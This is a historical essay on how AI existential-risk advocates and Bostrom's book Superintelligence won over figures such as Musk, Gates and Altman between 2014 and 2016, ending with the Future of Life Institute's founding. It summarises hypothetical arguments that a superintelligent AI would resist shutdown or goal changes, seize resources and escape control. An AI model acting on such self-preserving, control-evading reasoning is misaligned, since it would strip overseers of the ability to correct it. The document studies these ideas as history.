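# Winning prominent people over to AI existential risk, 2014 to 2016: Superintelligence, the Future of Life Institute and the consequences

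## Why did people worried about superintelligent AI want prominent allies?

Between 2014 and 2016, the idea that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could end humanity spread from a few small institutes and web forums to the public statements of famous people. The philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book-length case for the danger, in the summer of 2014. Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates voiced similar fears between October 2014 and January 2015, and in January 2015 the new Future of Life Institute (FLI) brought leading AI researchers to Puerto Rico to discuss them. Earlier advocates had made the argument for more than a decade with little money or standing. Their writings from those years show why they wanted prominent allies and to what extent they had planned to recruit them.

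### The concern, and the case for starting early

An existential risk, in Bostrom's definition, is one that threatens the early extinction of intelligent life from Earth or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential. A war that killed billions but left survivors able to rebuild would not qualify. Existential risks matter so much because of how many people could live in the future. If Earth stayed habitable for another billion years and supported a billion people at a time, each living a hundred years, 10<sup>16</sup> people would live, about a million times the number alive now. The loss of that future would be far greater than the deaths directly caused by the event that ended it. Muehlhauser (2012), in *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute*, used this argument to explain why his organisation existed, and admitted that it appeals only to people who care about those not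 yet born.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI that matches humans across most intellectual tasks; a superintelligence would far exceed the best humans in nearly all of them. Holden Karnofsky, who helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell and was a critic of the advocates, summarized their reasoning in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012). They argued that someone may build a machine vastly more intelligent than people within 20 to 100 years. It would probably have a goal and choose the actions that best advance it. Its intelligence would let it reshape the world in the process, and nobody would be able to stop it. The things people value make up a tiny share of all possible goals, so unless the builders take great care, the machine's goal would clash with human wishes.

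Muehlhauser and Bostrom, in *Why We Need Friendly AI*, gave two reasons to expect a clash of goals with a superintelligence to be fatal. A machine that improves itself also gets better at improving itself, so its lead over people could widen fast. And almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources, so a superintelligence would seek the resources people live on even if it had no malice and its goal were to solve a problem in mathematics. Alignment is the work of making a system pursue the goals its makers intend. Before 2014, advocates usually called the result "Friendly AI". AI safety is the wider field of research on keeping AI systems from causing serious harm.

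Karnofsky thought the argument skipped steps. He expected advanced AI to be a "tool" by default, like Google Maps, which ranks and displays routes but doesn't drive the car. He thought such a tool would be much safer than an agent acting on its own. Muehlhauser replied that agents would be more powerful and therefore more profitable, so even if six careful teams built tools, a seventh could still build an agent that destroyed the world.

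People could want alignment work to start at once without believing that AGI was close. Muehlhauser's reasons were that the technical problems might take a long time and need mathematical breakthroughs, that companies had strong incentives to build AI but weak ones to consider its global risks, and that the final stage could be sudden. It could be sudden because of a "computing overhang", in which powerful hardware is already plentiful when somebody works out the software. The world could then go from one general AI to billions as fast as a program can be copied. A participant in a 2013 strategy conversation transcribed by Open Philanthropy (2013) also worried that the quickest route to AGI was probably a massive patchwork of machine learning and narrow programs, very different from what a builder who cared about safety from the beginning would choose. If so, safety research begun at the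 last minute would come after the important design choices had been made.

### The advocates before 2014

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with two others in July 2000. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. According to the *Timeline of AI safety*, an online chronology, the institute officially set out to create a friendly, self-improving AI and only later emphasized preventing an unfriendly one. MIRI was tiny. Its staff told Karnofsky (2011) that they spent about $500,000 a year and had taken in between $500,000 and $700,000 over the previous year, including $250,000 from the investor Peter Thiel. Yudkowsky earned about $80,000, and the researcher Anna Salamon earned $36,000. In 2009, two employees stole about $118,000, more than a fifth of that year's budget.

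Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) had the advantage of being at Oxford University. Ough (2025), in *The Anti-Catastrophe League*, traces the institute to a gift of more than £70 million that James Martin, an information-technology entrepreneur, made to Oxford in 2005. A small portion went to FHI, enough to fund a few people for three years. According to FHI legend, Bostrom won Martin over at a university dinner by explaining existential risk, though Bostrom remembers no single turning point. The institute at first worked mainly on the ethics of human enhancement and turned towards AI in the early 2010s. A third group, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge University, attracted press coverage in November 2012 and launched the following July. All three groups were part of a wider community that included LessWrong, a forum on reasoning that Yudkowsky started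 in 2009 and that MIRI used to find recruits.

MIRI's *An Astounding Year* (2015) counted fewer than five people in the world working full-time on alignment in mid-2014. The post came out the day before a fundraising drive began, so MIRI had reason to make the starting point look low. But the figure is believable, because MIRI's own research team still had only three people a year later.

People worried about superintelligent AI had poor standing among AI researchers. Karnofsky told MIRI's staff in 2011 that the famous people who ought to know better mostly ignored them, and that the people he knew who were best placed to judge mostly disagreed. MIRI's publications were in philosophy, and it had no patents or products. Muehlhauser, by then its executive director, conceded in 2012 that its mission reminded people of science fiction and apocalyptic religion. But the leading AI textbook, by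 Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, had cited Yudkowsky since its 2009 edition and gave several pages to the risk. In a conversation GiveWell (2011) recorded, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn quoted Moshe Looks, Google's lead AGI developer, as telling fellow developers to listen to Yudkowsky "even if it's annoying to admit that he's right".

### Thiel, Tallinn and DeepMind

When Karnofsky complained that few impressive people endorsed MIRI, its staff mentioned Tallinn and Thiel first. They said Tallinn had spent several days going around the San Francisco Bay Area looking for someone with a good rebuttal, had found nobody, and had become a donor. That was more checking than most donors do, but it was a weak test of the argument, because people who have never taken an idea seriously seldom have a rebuttal ready.

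Thiel's support was harder to interpret. Karnofsky had found no public statement in which Thiel, or the futurist Ray Kurzweil, agreed with MIRI's specific views. After watching both speak at the Singularity Summit, MIRI's annual conference, he suspected that they disagreed with those views. Thiel seemed to want faster innovation in every field, which would be odd if he expected AGI to be catastrophic by default. Perhaps he simply liked ambitious technology. Even before Musk gave them anything, the advocates had faced the difficulty that a large donor may not hold the belief his gift appears to endorse.

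Their closest tie to industry was DeepMind, which Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded in 2010. Legg had earlier received a $10,000 prize from the Canadian branch of the Singularity Institute. By mid-2012 Yudkowsky was listing Hassabis among the leading people with a serious AGI programme, backed by several million dollars of venture capital. On 26 January 2014 Google announced that it had bought the company, and it set up an AI ethics board at the same time. The *Timeline of AI safety* lists Legg, Hassabis, Thiel and Tallinn as people "believed to have been influential" in the process, which is weak evidence for what happened in a private negotiation. If the belief is correct, a few sympathetic insiders persuaded one of the world's richest companies to set up an ethics board, which years of essays could not have done. But Legg, who had ties to the advocates, had also helped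 to start one of the companies most likely to build the superintelligent AI they feared.

### What allies could supply

The most obvious reason was that they needed money. In 2011, MIRI's staff estimated that a team able to build a friendly AI would cost several million dollars a year, many times what they had. Muehlhauser said MIRI had spent most of its effort on building a movement, and comparatively little on research, because it was short of funds and interested people. Thiel alone provided between a third and a half of its income, so one more rich supporter would have changed what the institute could attempt.

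Bostrom described a second benefit, access, when he compared his institute with MIRI. A base inside a university made it easier to hire young researchers and "also to get the ear of policy-makers and media". MIRI looked for similar openings in industry. In 2011 Yudkowsky planned to attend an AGI conference at Google, hoping to meet future members of a research team. MIRI's staff also saw a friend's job on Google's AGI team as a sign that outsiders took them seriously.

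Prominent supporters could also change how outsiders judged the argument. Few donors or officials can assess claims about machines that do not exist yet, so they look at who accepts the claims. Karnofsky did this openly. He wrote that, given the enormous implications of MIRI's claims, a well-argued case should have won better endorsements than it had, and he listed their absence among his reasons for not recommending donations. His opinion came to matter a good deal, because by 2016 he was running the foundation Open Philanthropy, which made AI risk a priority that year. However, he wanted a clear statement, on the record, that the specific arguments were right, from someone he had reason to find impressive. A celebrity who expressed general alarm could draw attention to the issue but would provide little evidence that those arguments were right.

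People worried about AI also faced ridicule. Karnofsky, writing for GiveWell (2010), thought it a shame that many people laughed off discussion of AI's risks. Researchers depend on colleagues for jobs, grants and reviews, so voicing an opinion that sounds like a film plot can hurt their careers. If half a department privately worries but each worrier thinks they are alone, nobody speaks, and the silence reinforces that belief. A respected person can break the deadlock with a public statement, because the statement becomes common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows about it, knows that others know, and so on. This motive for seeking prominent allies fits the advocates' situation well, but there is little direct evidence for it before 2014. MIRI instead sought academic respect through mathematics. MIRI (2013) argued in its strategy for that year that a precisely stated problem can interest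 a mathematician who does not care about AI risk at all. Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medal winner, commented on a draft result within hours of the institute posting it.

### Would the world's elites cope unaided?

In a 2013 LessWrong post, *Will the world's elites navigate the creation of AI just fine?*, Muehlhauser asked whether elites, by which he meant the world's leading decision-makers, would manage the arrival of human-level AI well without the special efforts that Bostrom and Yudkowsky wanted. He began with the hopeful case, in a form he credited to the researcher Carl Shulman. On this argument, AI will probably give visible warning, because performance in fields such as vision, speech and games mostly improves smoothly. Once warned, elites will probably take precautions, as they did against asteroids, and self-interest favours caution more clearly with AI than with climate change. The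 precautions will probably suffice, because leaders can find good advice by simple markers such as Nobel prizes and can put early AIs to work on the safety problem.

He doubted every link in this chain. He put the chance of no visible warning above 10%, thought elites often failed to act even with plenty of notice, and expected their precautions to fall short. If each of the three links had an 80% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, the whole chain would hold only about half the time.

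Muehlhauser's follow-up, *Elites and AI* (2013), answered the question with "probably not". It also collected other people's opinions, but warned that the sample was unrepresentative. The cryptographer Wei Dai expected mainstream elites to scramble at the last minute, probably too late. Jonah Sinick, a former GiveWell researcher, was hopeful because the world had built more than 10,000 nuclear weapons and used two, and because even people indifferent to the distant future would want to avoid a catastrophe that killed them. Paul Christiano, later a leading alignment researcher, thought people would see AGI coming, perhaps years ahead, and that governments and competent researchers would turn to safety as it approached.

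The disagreement affects how useful it would be to recruit allies early. On Christiano's picture, the allies would turn up by themselves. One of Muehlhauser's own grounds for pessimism was that elites blunder even when well warned, and if so, winning them over early achieves little. Early recruitment is most useful in a world like Wei Dai's, where powerful people would act but would start too late. The remark about Nobel prizes also favors recruitment, since leaders who find their experts by prestige will not hear about a danger that no prestigious person mentions. But Muehlhauser drew no such conclusion in either post. He asked readers for historical parallels and for studies of how elites decide. MIRI also commissioned Sinick to examine how policy-makers had handled comparable events. MIRI's *How well will policy-makers handle AGI?* (2013) gives the purpose as working out how much effort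 AI risk deserved relative to other concerns, which is research into priorities rather than a plan to win over anyone in particular.

### The fear of starting a race

Muehlhauser's survey also contained the best argument for keeping quiet. The economist James Miller described a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the American and Chinese militaries each choose whether to develop superhuman AI slowly or quickly, and going slowly lowers the chance of destroying the world. If the United States expects China to go slowly, it may go quickly because that makes it much more likely to finish first. If it expects China to go quickly, it may do the same to avoid losing. China reasons the same way, so both hurry and end up worse off than if they had kept an agreement to go slowly.

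Miller saw a related problem with companies, which he explained with a horse race. A bet that pays five times the stake but wins only one time in ten is normally a bad one, because it returns on average half the stake. But if the world will end when the horse loses, a gambler would bet everything he has, because his money will be worthless unless he wins. Investors who think like this would invest heavily in dangerous AI because of the danger.

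The economist Robin Hanson called Miller's assumptions extreme and unlikely, without explaining why. Salamon, then also at MIRI, had given a reason for hope in an earlier discussion: a country that got the atomic bomb first stood to gain by it, whereas nobody profits from an AI that runs away and kills everyone. She and Miller differed over whether rivals who understood the danger would still run. For anyone thinking of alerting powerful people, a good deal therefore hung on what those people would take away from the warning. The sentence "this machine could control everything" describes a threat and a prize, and a listener who believes the second part more than the first has been given a motive to build. (Whether something like this happened after 2014 is still in dispute.)

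Evidence from the time gives limited support to the claim in Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026) that the field worked as quietly as possible to avoid attracting attention that might start an AI race. MIRI's staff told Karnofsky in 2011 that publishing knowledge useful for building AGI could be dangerous, but they were talking about technical results. They spoke openly about the danger itself. They had run a public conference for years and called part of their own work "evangelism".

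### Plan or hindsight

In 2011 and 2012 the advocates wanted prestige. MIRI's staff told Karnofsky that they were trying to publish in academic journals and "working to gain more prestigious affiliations". When he complained again in 2012 about the lack of impressive endorsements, Muehlhauser replied that, as far as he knew, the institute had not tried very hard to get any, but that this was changing.

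Within a year MIRI had moved the other way. It sold the Singularity Summit to Singularity University in December 2012, and in April 2013 it announced that it would put much less effort into public outreach. MIRI explained that it was unclear whether more outreach would achieve much, and that FHI and CSER were now doing this work with a university prestige it could not match. It did not cite a race as a reason. MIRI was deliberately leaving public persuasion to the groups with the most prestigious affiliations, but it, at least, was not campaigning to enlist famous technologists.

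MIRI saw little benefit from its talks and networking events in 2013. Its staff spoke about controlling superintelligence at Stanford, Oxford, Facebook and two smaller companies, to audiences that Muehlhauser recalled as 15 to 40 people, and saw no specific sign that the talks had helped. MIRI's *2013 in Review* said networking events "seem to have produced negligible value" because newcomers had too many unfamiliar ideas to absorb at once. The most common entry point for people who later did something useful was *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Yudkowsky's online novel about clear thinking.

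By July 2015, with Musk's money already paying for research, MIRI was telling its long-time backers that much of the new momentum could "plausibly be traced back" to exchanges at the early summits and on blogs. That may be true, but MIRI made this judgement after the fact, in a letter to donors, and had not predicted these events eighteen months earlier. In its plans for 2014, the institute expected to cut direct outreach further. It would probably help promote Bostrom's forthcoming book, but it classed that as outreach to researchers because the book was a scholarly monograph.

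## How did Superintelligence win famous readers?

MIRI had expected *Superintelligence* to reach researchers, but within nine months of publication Elon Musk, Bill Gates and Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, had all recommended it in public. According to *The Doomsday Invention*, a long *New Yorker* profile (Khatchadourian, 2015), the book began as the AI chapter of a survey of existential risks that Bostrom was writing. The chapter outgrew the others, and he moved it into its own file.

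### The argument of the book

Bostrom opens Superintelligence with a fable about sparrows who decide that an owl could protect and advise them, and set off to steal an owl egg. They expect an egg to be hard to find, so they put off learning how to tame an owl until they have one. Bostrom leaves the story unfinished and spends the rest of the book on the equivalent problem for AI, which is how to control a superintelligence before anyone builds it.

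Bostrom is cautious about predicting when human-level AI will arrive. In a passage quoted in Brundage's 2015 review, *Taking Superintelligence Seriously*, Bostrom writes that it has "a fairly sizeable chance" of arriving by mid-century but could also come considerably sooner or much later. He considers other routes to superintelligence, such as genetic enhancement or running a copy of a human brain as software. He thinks AI is the most plausible route because people can copy a program, edit it and give it more memory, which they cannot easily do with a brain.

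Human-level AI might not stay at that level for long. Bostrom borrows from Yudkowsky the idea that the gap between a village idiot and Einstein is small compared with the gap between Einstein and a superintelligence. Researchers could spend decades getting from the abilities of a mouse to those of a chimpanzee and then of the village idiot, see nothing alarming, and be one step away from a machine that surpasses everybody. He expresses the speed of that step as a ratio:

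rate of improvement in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the skilled effort spent making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard it is to make it smarter. While human programmers do the work, optimization power grows slowly. Past a "crossover point", the system contributes most of the effort itself, so every gain in intelligence adds to the effort behind the next. If recalcitrance stays constant and optimization power rises in proportion to intelligence, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance rises in the same proportion, the two effects cancel and intelligence grows at a steady pace.

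Critics questioned both halves of the ratio. Katja Grace, who studies the pace of AI progress, found surprisingly little evidence that spending more on a technology makes it advance much faster, which casts doubt on how much extra optimization power would achieve. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks), suspected that recalcitrance might climb steeply. He thought AI research could hit a wall of "exponentially growing complexities", and that human intelligence may face the same wall, which could explain why whales and elephants are not superintelligent despite having bigger brains than people. Bengio admitted that this was an informed guess. Bostrom's fast takeoff was also an informed guess. He called it a serious possibility but allowed that a slow takeoff "cannot be excluded".

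Bostrom argues that if one project pulled far enough ahead, it could achieve its goals on a global scale, whatever they were. Robin Hanson thought this was the least plausible step. To him, "intelligence" was a name for having many good mental tools, and because people all over the world improve those tools separately, he could not see how one project would get so far ahead of everyone else.

A dominant machine's actions would depend on its goals, and Bostrom makes two claims about them. The orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. An agent as clever as Einstein could want only to count the blades of grass in a yard. The instrumental convergence thesis extends the argument that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to seek resources. Agents with very different final goals will probably also want to survive, keep their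 goals unchanged, become smarter and develop better technology. A machine that counts grass cannot finish if somebody switches it off or changes its goal, so it has a reason to prevent both.

Bostrom published his best-known illustration of the two claims together in 2003. In it, a system told to increase a paperclip factory's output ends up converting the Earth, and then parts of space, into places for making paperclips. Kinder instructions could fail too. Bostrom's colleague Stuart Armstrong suggested that an AI told to keep people "safe and happy" might seal them in concrete coffins on heroin drips.

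People therefore have to solve the control problem before the first superintelligence exists, because afterwards the machine would have the ability and a reason to stop them from correcting it. Bostrom finds that most of the obvious safeguards are surprisingly dangerous. One is an "oracle" that only answers questions, similar to the tool Karnofsky had proposed. Bostrom told Khatchadourian that an oracle might contain "agent-like processes", so a simple question could set off a chain of actions in the world. He also worried that the control problem would take longer to solve than AI itself. Brundage noted that none of the better solutions in the book was detailed enough for anyone to build soon.

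### What suited influential readers

Bostrom believed that the subject's reputation had kept serious people away. "Traditionally, this topic domain has been occupied by cranks," he told Khatchadourian, and academics did not want to be mistaken for them. Bostrom had a post at Oxford, and Oxford University Press published his book. A reviewer for the website Doof Media, who had followed the subject for a decade, thought the book's purpose was to lend the subject credibility. Yudkowsky had already made most of the arguments, but critics could dismiss him as a high-school dropout who wrote Harry Potter fan fiction. Once an Oxford professor quoted him, serious people could discuss his ideas openly, and journalists usually credited them to Bostrom.

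Superintelligence has a long section on Hanson's imagined future of simulated human minds, which fits awkwardly with the main argument. The same reviewer suspected that Bostrom included it to borrow Hanson's standing as an established academic. Bostrom and his colleague Anders Sandberg had written an influential paper on simulating brains, which is a simpler explanation for his interest. But Khatchadourian agreed that the book was not meant to be deeply original. Its contribution was to apply the standards of analytic philosophy to a messy collection of ideas from the margins of academia.

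The book's tone helped, since an executive who distrusted prophets of doom could see that Bostrom admitted uncertainty. He writes that many of its points are probably wrong, and adds in an endnote that he doesn't know which ones. He also asked little of his readers, who had to believe only that the risk deserved serious work now, not that catastrophe was likely or near. A rich person could act on that belief by paying for research. Bostrom also didn't want people to give up AI, and people who had made their fortunes in technology could accept this more easily than a demand to stop. He had spent much of his life among transhumanists, who hope that technology will end disease and even death, and he told an audience at the Royal Society in 2015 that it would be "tragic" if people never developed machine intelligence to its full capacity.

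Finally, Bostrom gave readers comparisons they could repeat in a sentence. He wrote that the fate of gorillas now depends more on people than on gorillas, and that humanity's fate could come to depend on machines in the same way. He also wrote that people facing an intelligence explosion are "like small children playing with a bomb". It is hard to know which of these features mattered most to any famous reader, but public statements by several of them show what they took from the book.

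### The endorsements in order

The earliest of the well-known warnings came before the book. On 1 May 2014, Stephen Hawking, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek used the release of *Transcendence*, a film about a superintelligent machine, to argue in The Independent that creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last. They wrote that people were treating AI more or less as if aliens had said they would arrive in a few decades and humanity had replied only that it would leave the lights on. The article's headline began with the name of Hawking, the most famous of the four, although Russell was the only one who worked in AI.

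Hawking, Russell and Tegmark named FHI, MIRI, CSER and FLI as the few places doing serious research, and did not mention Bostrom's book. All three were already advisers to CSER, as its *Complacency in the face of AI risk* notes. Doof Media's reviewer listed Hawking and Russell among the people *Superintelligence* had influenced, but both had spoken publicly about AI risk before the book appeared.

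Musk was also worried before he read it. He had invested in DeepMind and in Vicarious, another AI company, and told CNBC on 17 June 2014 that he had done so to "keep an eye on" the technology rather than to make money. He was vague about the danger. He mentioned the *Terminator* films, and when an interviewer asked what anybody could do about it, he answered, "I don't know." Some LessWrong users who discussed the interview in *Elon Musk interested in AI safety* thought that anyone who brought up *Terminator* had misunderstood the problem, because it suggests a machine that turns evil. Others hoped that he might still end up supporting MIRI.

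On 3 August Musk tweeted that *Superintelligence* was worth reading and that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes* (Pasick, 2014) reprinted this and a second tweet, in which Musk hoped that humans were not just the "biological boot loader for digital superintelligence". (A boot loader is a small program that starts a computer's main system and is then no longer needed.) Musk was an early reader, as the book was not due out in the United States until 1 September, according to ABC News' *What Elon Musk Says Could Be More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons* (2014).

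At a conference in San Francisco in early October, Musk told the biographer Walter Isaacson that he feared a machine capable of "recursive self-improvement" whose "utility function", the measure of success that it tries to maximize, was bad for humanity. He said a program built to get rid of spam might decide that the best method was to get rid of the humans who cause it. *Elon Musk says your spam filter might kill you* (Geier, 2014) reported this as a fear of machines that become sentient and decide to wipe people out. But Musk's example, which is close to Bostrom's paperclip factory, requires neither sentience nor malice.

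In less than four months, Musk went from mentioning *Terminator* to giving a short version of Bostrom's argument. *Superintelligence* is the most likely reason, though he could have learned the argument elsewhere. The Christian Science Monitor's *Will the machines take over?* reported that he had also recommended *Our Final Invention*, a book on the same danger by the journalist James Barrat. CSER's *Elon Musk warns of existential risk from AI* records that he had joined CSER's advisory board several months before late October. *Superintelligence* probably gave Musk a clearer account of what he already feared and a respectable book to recommend.

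Musk made his most famous remark about AI on 24 October 2014, at a symposium for the centenary of the aeronautics department at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). After he had been on stage for about an hour, an audience member asked whether he planned to enter the field himself and whether AI was close to ready. According to the transcript in The Daily Dot's *Elon Musk compares AI research to satanic ritual*, Musk replied that AI was probably the biggest existential threat and that he was increasingly inclined to favour national or international regulation. He then said, "With artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon." He compared developers to the man in such stories who is sure he can control the demon with his pentagram and holy water. Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014) adds that he was so caught up in the subject that he had to ask the next questioner to repeat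 herself.

The image suited Bostrom's argument in that the man with the pentagram, like the sparrows, calls up something powerful before he knows how to control it. But it also distorted the argument, because a demon is evil and Bostrom's point was that a machine could be dangerous without being evil. Headline writers preferred the demon to the call for regulation, and HotHardware's *Could It Be SATAN?!* was typical.

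Tegmark, who was planning the Puerto Rico conference, was dismayed. He recalled in his book *Life 3.0* that most media reported only the phrase, generally out of context (passage reproduced in Huang (2025), *Too Short for a Blog Post, Too Long for a Tweet 503*). He wanted to bring researchers together around what they agreed on, whereas journalists gained readers by emphasizing their disagreements. Tegmark had a stake in quieter coverage, but the headlines support his account. Musk's endorsement brought the cause much attention but also made it look more eccentric to the AI researchers Tegmark hoped to win over.

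Gates joined in on 28 January 2015, when a Reddit user asked him how much of an existential threat superintelligence would be. He expected machines to do many jobs first, which could be good if people managed it well, and to become intelligent enough to be a concern a few decades later. He agreed with "Elon Musk and some others" and could not understand why some people were unconcerned. Quartz's *Bill Gates joins Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking in saying artificial intelligence is scary* grouped him with the other two men. The Week's *Bill Gates* pointed out that he disagreed with Eric Horvitz, a senior researcher at Microsoft, the company Gates had founded. A few days earlier, Horvitz had said he did not believe that AI posed great risks.

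Gates did not mention Bostrom in that answer, but he recommended *Superintelligence* on 29 March at the Boao Forum in southern China, in a conversation with Musk and Robin Li, the head of the Chinese technology company Baidu. CSER's *Bill Gates and Elon Musk on the "Huge Challenge" of Artifical Intelligence* (2015) quotes him saying he would "highly recommend" the book. Musk compared AI to nuclear research, in which releasing energy is easy and containing it is hard, and wanted vastly more effort to go into safety than into advancing AI. Tegmark's *Gates & Musk discuss AI* (2015) quotes Gates on people who saw no problem: "How can they not see what a huge challenge this is?" Bostrom may have persuaded Gates, whose statements came several months after the book was published. But Gates had cited Musk in January, so Musk's opinion may have counted for at least as much.

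Altman gave the fullest written statement. In February 2015 he published a two-part blog post that called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He explained that a machine would not have to be evil to harm people, because most goals could make use of resources that humans now use, just as people wash their hands without wishing bacteria any harm. He called *Superintelligence* "the best thing I've seen on this topic". Soon afterwards he published *Technology predictions*, a short post listing famously wrong forecasts. The last was the opinion that superhuman machine intelligence is "prima facie ridiculous", which he attributed to "many otherwise smart people" in 2015.

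Altman then proposed that governments regulate the work. He wrote that, in an ideal world, regulation would "slow down the bad guys and speed up ...". He wanted governments to watch for groups making rapid progress and to require safeguards, such as keeping advanced systems on computers with no outside connection and having humans approve each round of software self-improvement. He also wanted them to fund research by groups that complied.

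Of all the famous readers, Altman stayed closest to Bostrom's reasoning, but he also had sources of his own. As a student in Stanford's AI laboratory he had learned that programs often achieve their goals in ways nobody predicted, and neural networks had recently done better than he expected. He thanked Muehlhauser, one of MIRI's leaders, and Karnofsky, its best-known critic, among others, for reading drafts. He gave special thanks to Dario Amodei, who later became head of the AI company Anthropic.

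### Sales, timing and borrowed reputations

Khatchadourian called the book a "*Times* best-seller", and others have repeated the word. Its documented position is 17th on the *New York Times* list of best-selling science books for August 2014, which is impressive for a dense work of philosophy but a long way from the top of the main list. Musk's tweets appeared that month, before the announced American release date, so he may well have increased early sales. But the book had already attracted notice without him, as an old version of its encyclopaedia entry, *Superintelligence*, lists reviews in the *Financial Times* on 13 July and the *Guardian* on 17 July.

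AI had also made striking advances recently, and Khatchadourian suggested that this was why the book drew a strong reaction. In 2013 DeepMind reported that one system had learned to play seven Atari video games with no instruction except to improve its score. It beat all earlier programs at six of them and played three at a superhuman level. Technology investors would have noticed this even without Bostrom's book, and Musk, an early investor in DeepMind, was especially well placed to follow it. A book making the same argument in 2004 would probably have found fewer famous readers.

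The endorsements were also less independent than they appear. Gates cited Musk. Khatchadourian reported that the moral philosophers Peter Singer and Derek Parfit considered the book important, but Bostrom had once lodged in Parfit's house and, according to Ough, collected the rent from the other lodgers. The Future of Humanity Institute put praise from Gates, Musk and the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson at the top of its page about the book, where it could influence later readers. The page quoted Musk's advice to be "super careful with AI" but left out his next sentence, about nuclear weapons.

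The book's success gave Bostrom the access he had wanted for his institute. By 2015 he was travelling nearly every month to speak to audiences including Google's staff and a presidential commission in Washington. Edge (2015), which runs a website and events for prominent scientists and technologists, listed him at its "Billionaires' Dinner" alongside the Google executive Salar Kamangar. In October he briefed a United Nations committee. These invitations are better evidence of the book's influence than the celebrity quotations, because each gave him a chance to make the whole argument to powerful people.

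### Reviews and the argument in the press

Brundage thought *Superintelligence* was "by far the best work on these issues to date". His main complaint was that it offered little practical advice. Bostrom wanted society to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, and wanted superintelligence to be developed only "for the benefit of all of humanity". But he hardly explained which technologies he meant, or how to get competing companies to cooperate.

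Brundage was harsher about the press. Opinion writers had been "debunking" Musk and Gates by pointing out how limited existing AI was. This did not rebut Bostrom, who had never denied those limits and argued that control was hard enough to justify research even if highly intelligent machines were decades away. The endorsers were partly responsible for the confusion, since Musk's tweet of 3 August, which compared AI to nuclear weapons, mentioned neither the possible long timescale nor the need for research. But reporters made the confusion worse, as when Pasick's headline presented the tweet as a warning about robots.

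Some experts did answer Bostrom's actual argument. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, mocked the fear of intelligent machines as a "Frankenstein complex", but accepted that the field would one day face profound philosophical questions. He thought it was too early to work on them productively. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford called it "ridiculous" to discuss such things when AI was "eons away". Russell answered this objection with a story from physics. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard read the remark in the papers the next day, went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The example shows that a leading expert's confidence that something is far away can be weak evidence, though it doesn't show that AI was close.

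Jaron Lanier, a technology writer and Microsoft researcher, refused to treat the matter as a debate. He told Khatchadourian that it was "really about religion", and that people were dramatizing their beliefs with a story about the end of days. This may be true of some believers, but it does not show where the argument is wrong. Khatchadourian also found parts of the book hard to take seriously, and sensed that beneath its careful mapping of scenarios was an argument Bostrom seemed afraid to state openly. He thought the book had helped to create a polarized atmosphere, in which researchers who saw some merit in both sides found it difficult to say so.

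At the Royal Society, Khatchadourian also watched Bostrom talk with Geoffrey Hinton, a central figure in deep learning who then worked at Google. Hinton did not expect AI before 2070 and thought governments would use it to terrorize people. He told Khatchadourian that less intelligent things had no good record of controlling more intelligent ones. When Bostrom asked why he did the research anyway, Hinton replied that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". Hinton already shared much of Bostrom's pessimism, so Bostrom had little need to persuade him of the danger.

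### Later judgements

Ough interviewed Bostrom in 2024, shortly after Oxford closed FHI. Ough thinks that without the institute, people would still have invented the field of AI governance, but would have had fewer experts and recognized the danger more slowly. That seems reasonable, given how few people worked on the subject before 2014, although his judgment covers two decades of the institute's work, not just one book.

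Seth Baum, who works at a think tank on global catastrophic risk, told Ough that the paperclip maximiser was an outdated style of forecast. AI seemed to be heading towards many systems rather than a single one that breaks out and takes over the world, roughly as Hanson had predicted in 2014. But Baum thought it "a little harsh" to call the forecast a mistake, since Bostrom wrote before there was much AI to study and the technology could still develop as he predicted. He also compared Bostrom favourably with Hawking, who had spoken about humanity's destiny without acquiring deep expertise in it. Carla Cremer, a former FHI scholar, was much more critical. She thought much of the institute's research was of low quality and perhaps even harmful, because it treated AI, pandemics and climate change as separate dangers and neglected the institutions that produce them all.

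Ough also raises the possibility that the book worked too well, since Altman might have been less aware of the power of AGI if Bostrom had described it less vividly. Altman's post is some evidence against this, because he traced his interest partly to recent results in machine learning and to his undergraduate adviser at Stanford, who had suggested that a single algorithm might underlie all intelligence. He could have come to believe in AGI without Bostrom, though it is less clear that he would have seen it as the most important event of the century.

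When Ough asked whether FHI had done good, Bostrom said it was "too early to tell" and compared the question to asking about the French Revolution. There would be reactions, he said, and then reactions to the reactions. He was confident only that, if humanity is better off being able to think and deliberate about these questions, FHI had helped it do so sooner.

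## How did the Future of Life Institute's conferences work?

By the end of 2014, Musk and other famous readers had taken up Bostrom's argument, but most of the people who built AI systems had not. FLI tried to reach them through two invitation-only conferences, in Puerto Rico in January 2015 and at Asilomar, on the California coast, in January 2017. Its founders planned the first to address the reasons AI researchers might not come.

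### A New Year's resolution

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, had worried since he was fourteen that people were gaining powerful technology faster than they learned to manage it. He resolved that in 2014 he would not complain about anything without thinking seriously about what he could do to change it. In *Life 3.0*, Tegmark (2017) describes how he and his wife, Meia Chita-Tegmark, spent a book tour that January planning a non-profit organisation. She insisted on a positive name, as far as possible from "Doom & Gloom Institute". Bostrom already had the Future of Humanity Institute, so they settled on the Future of Life Institute.

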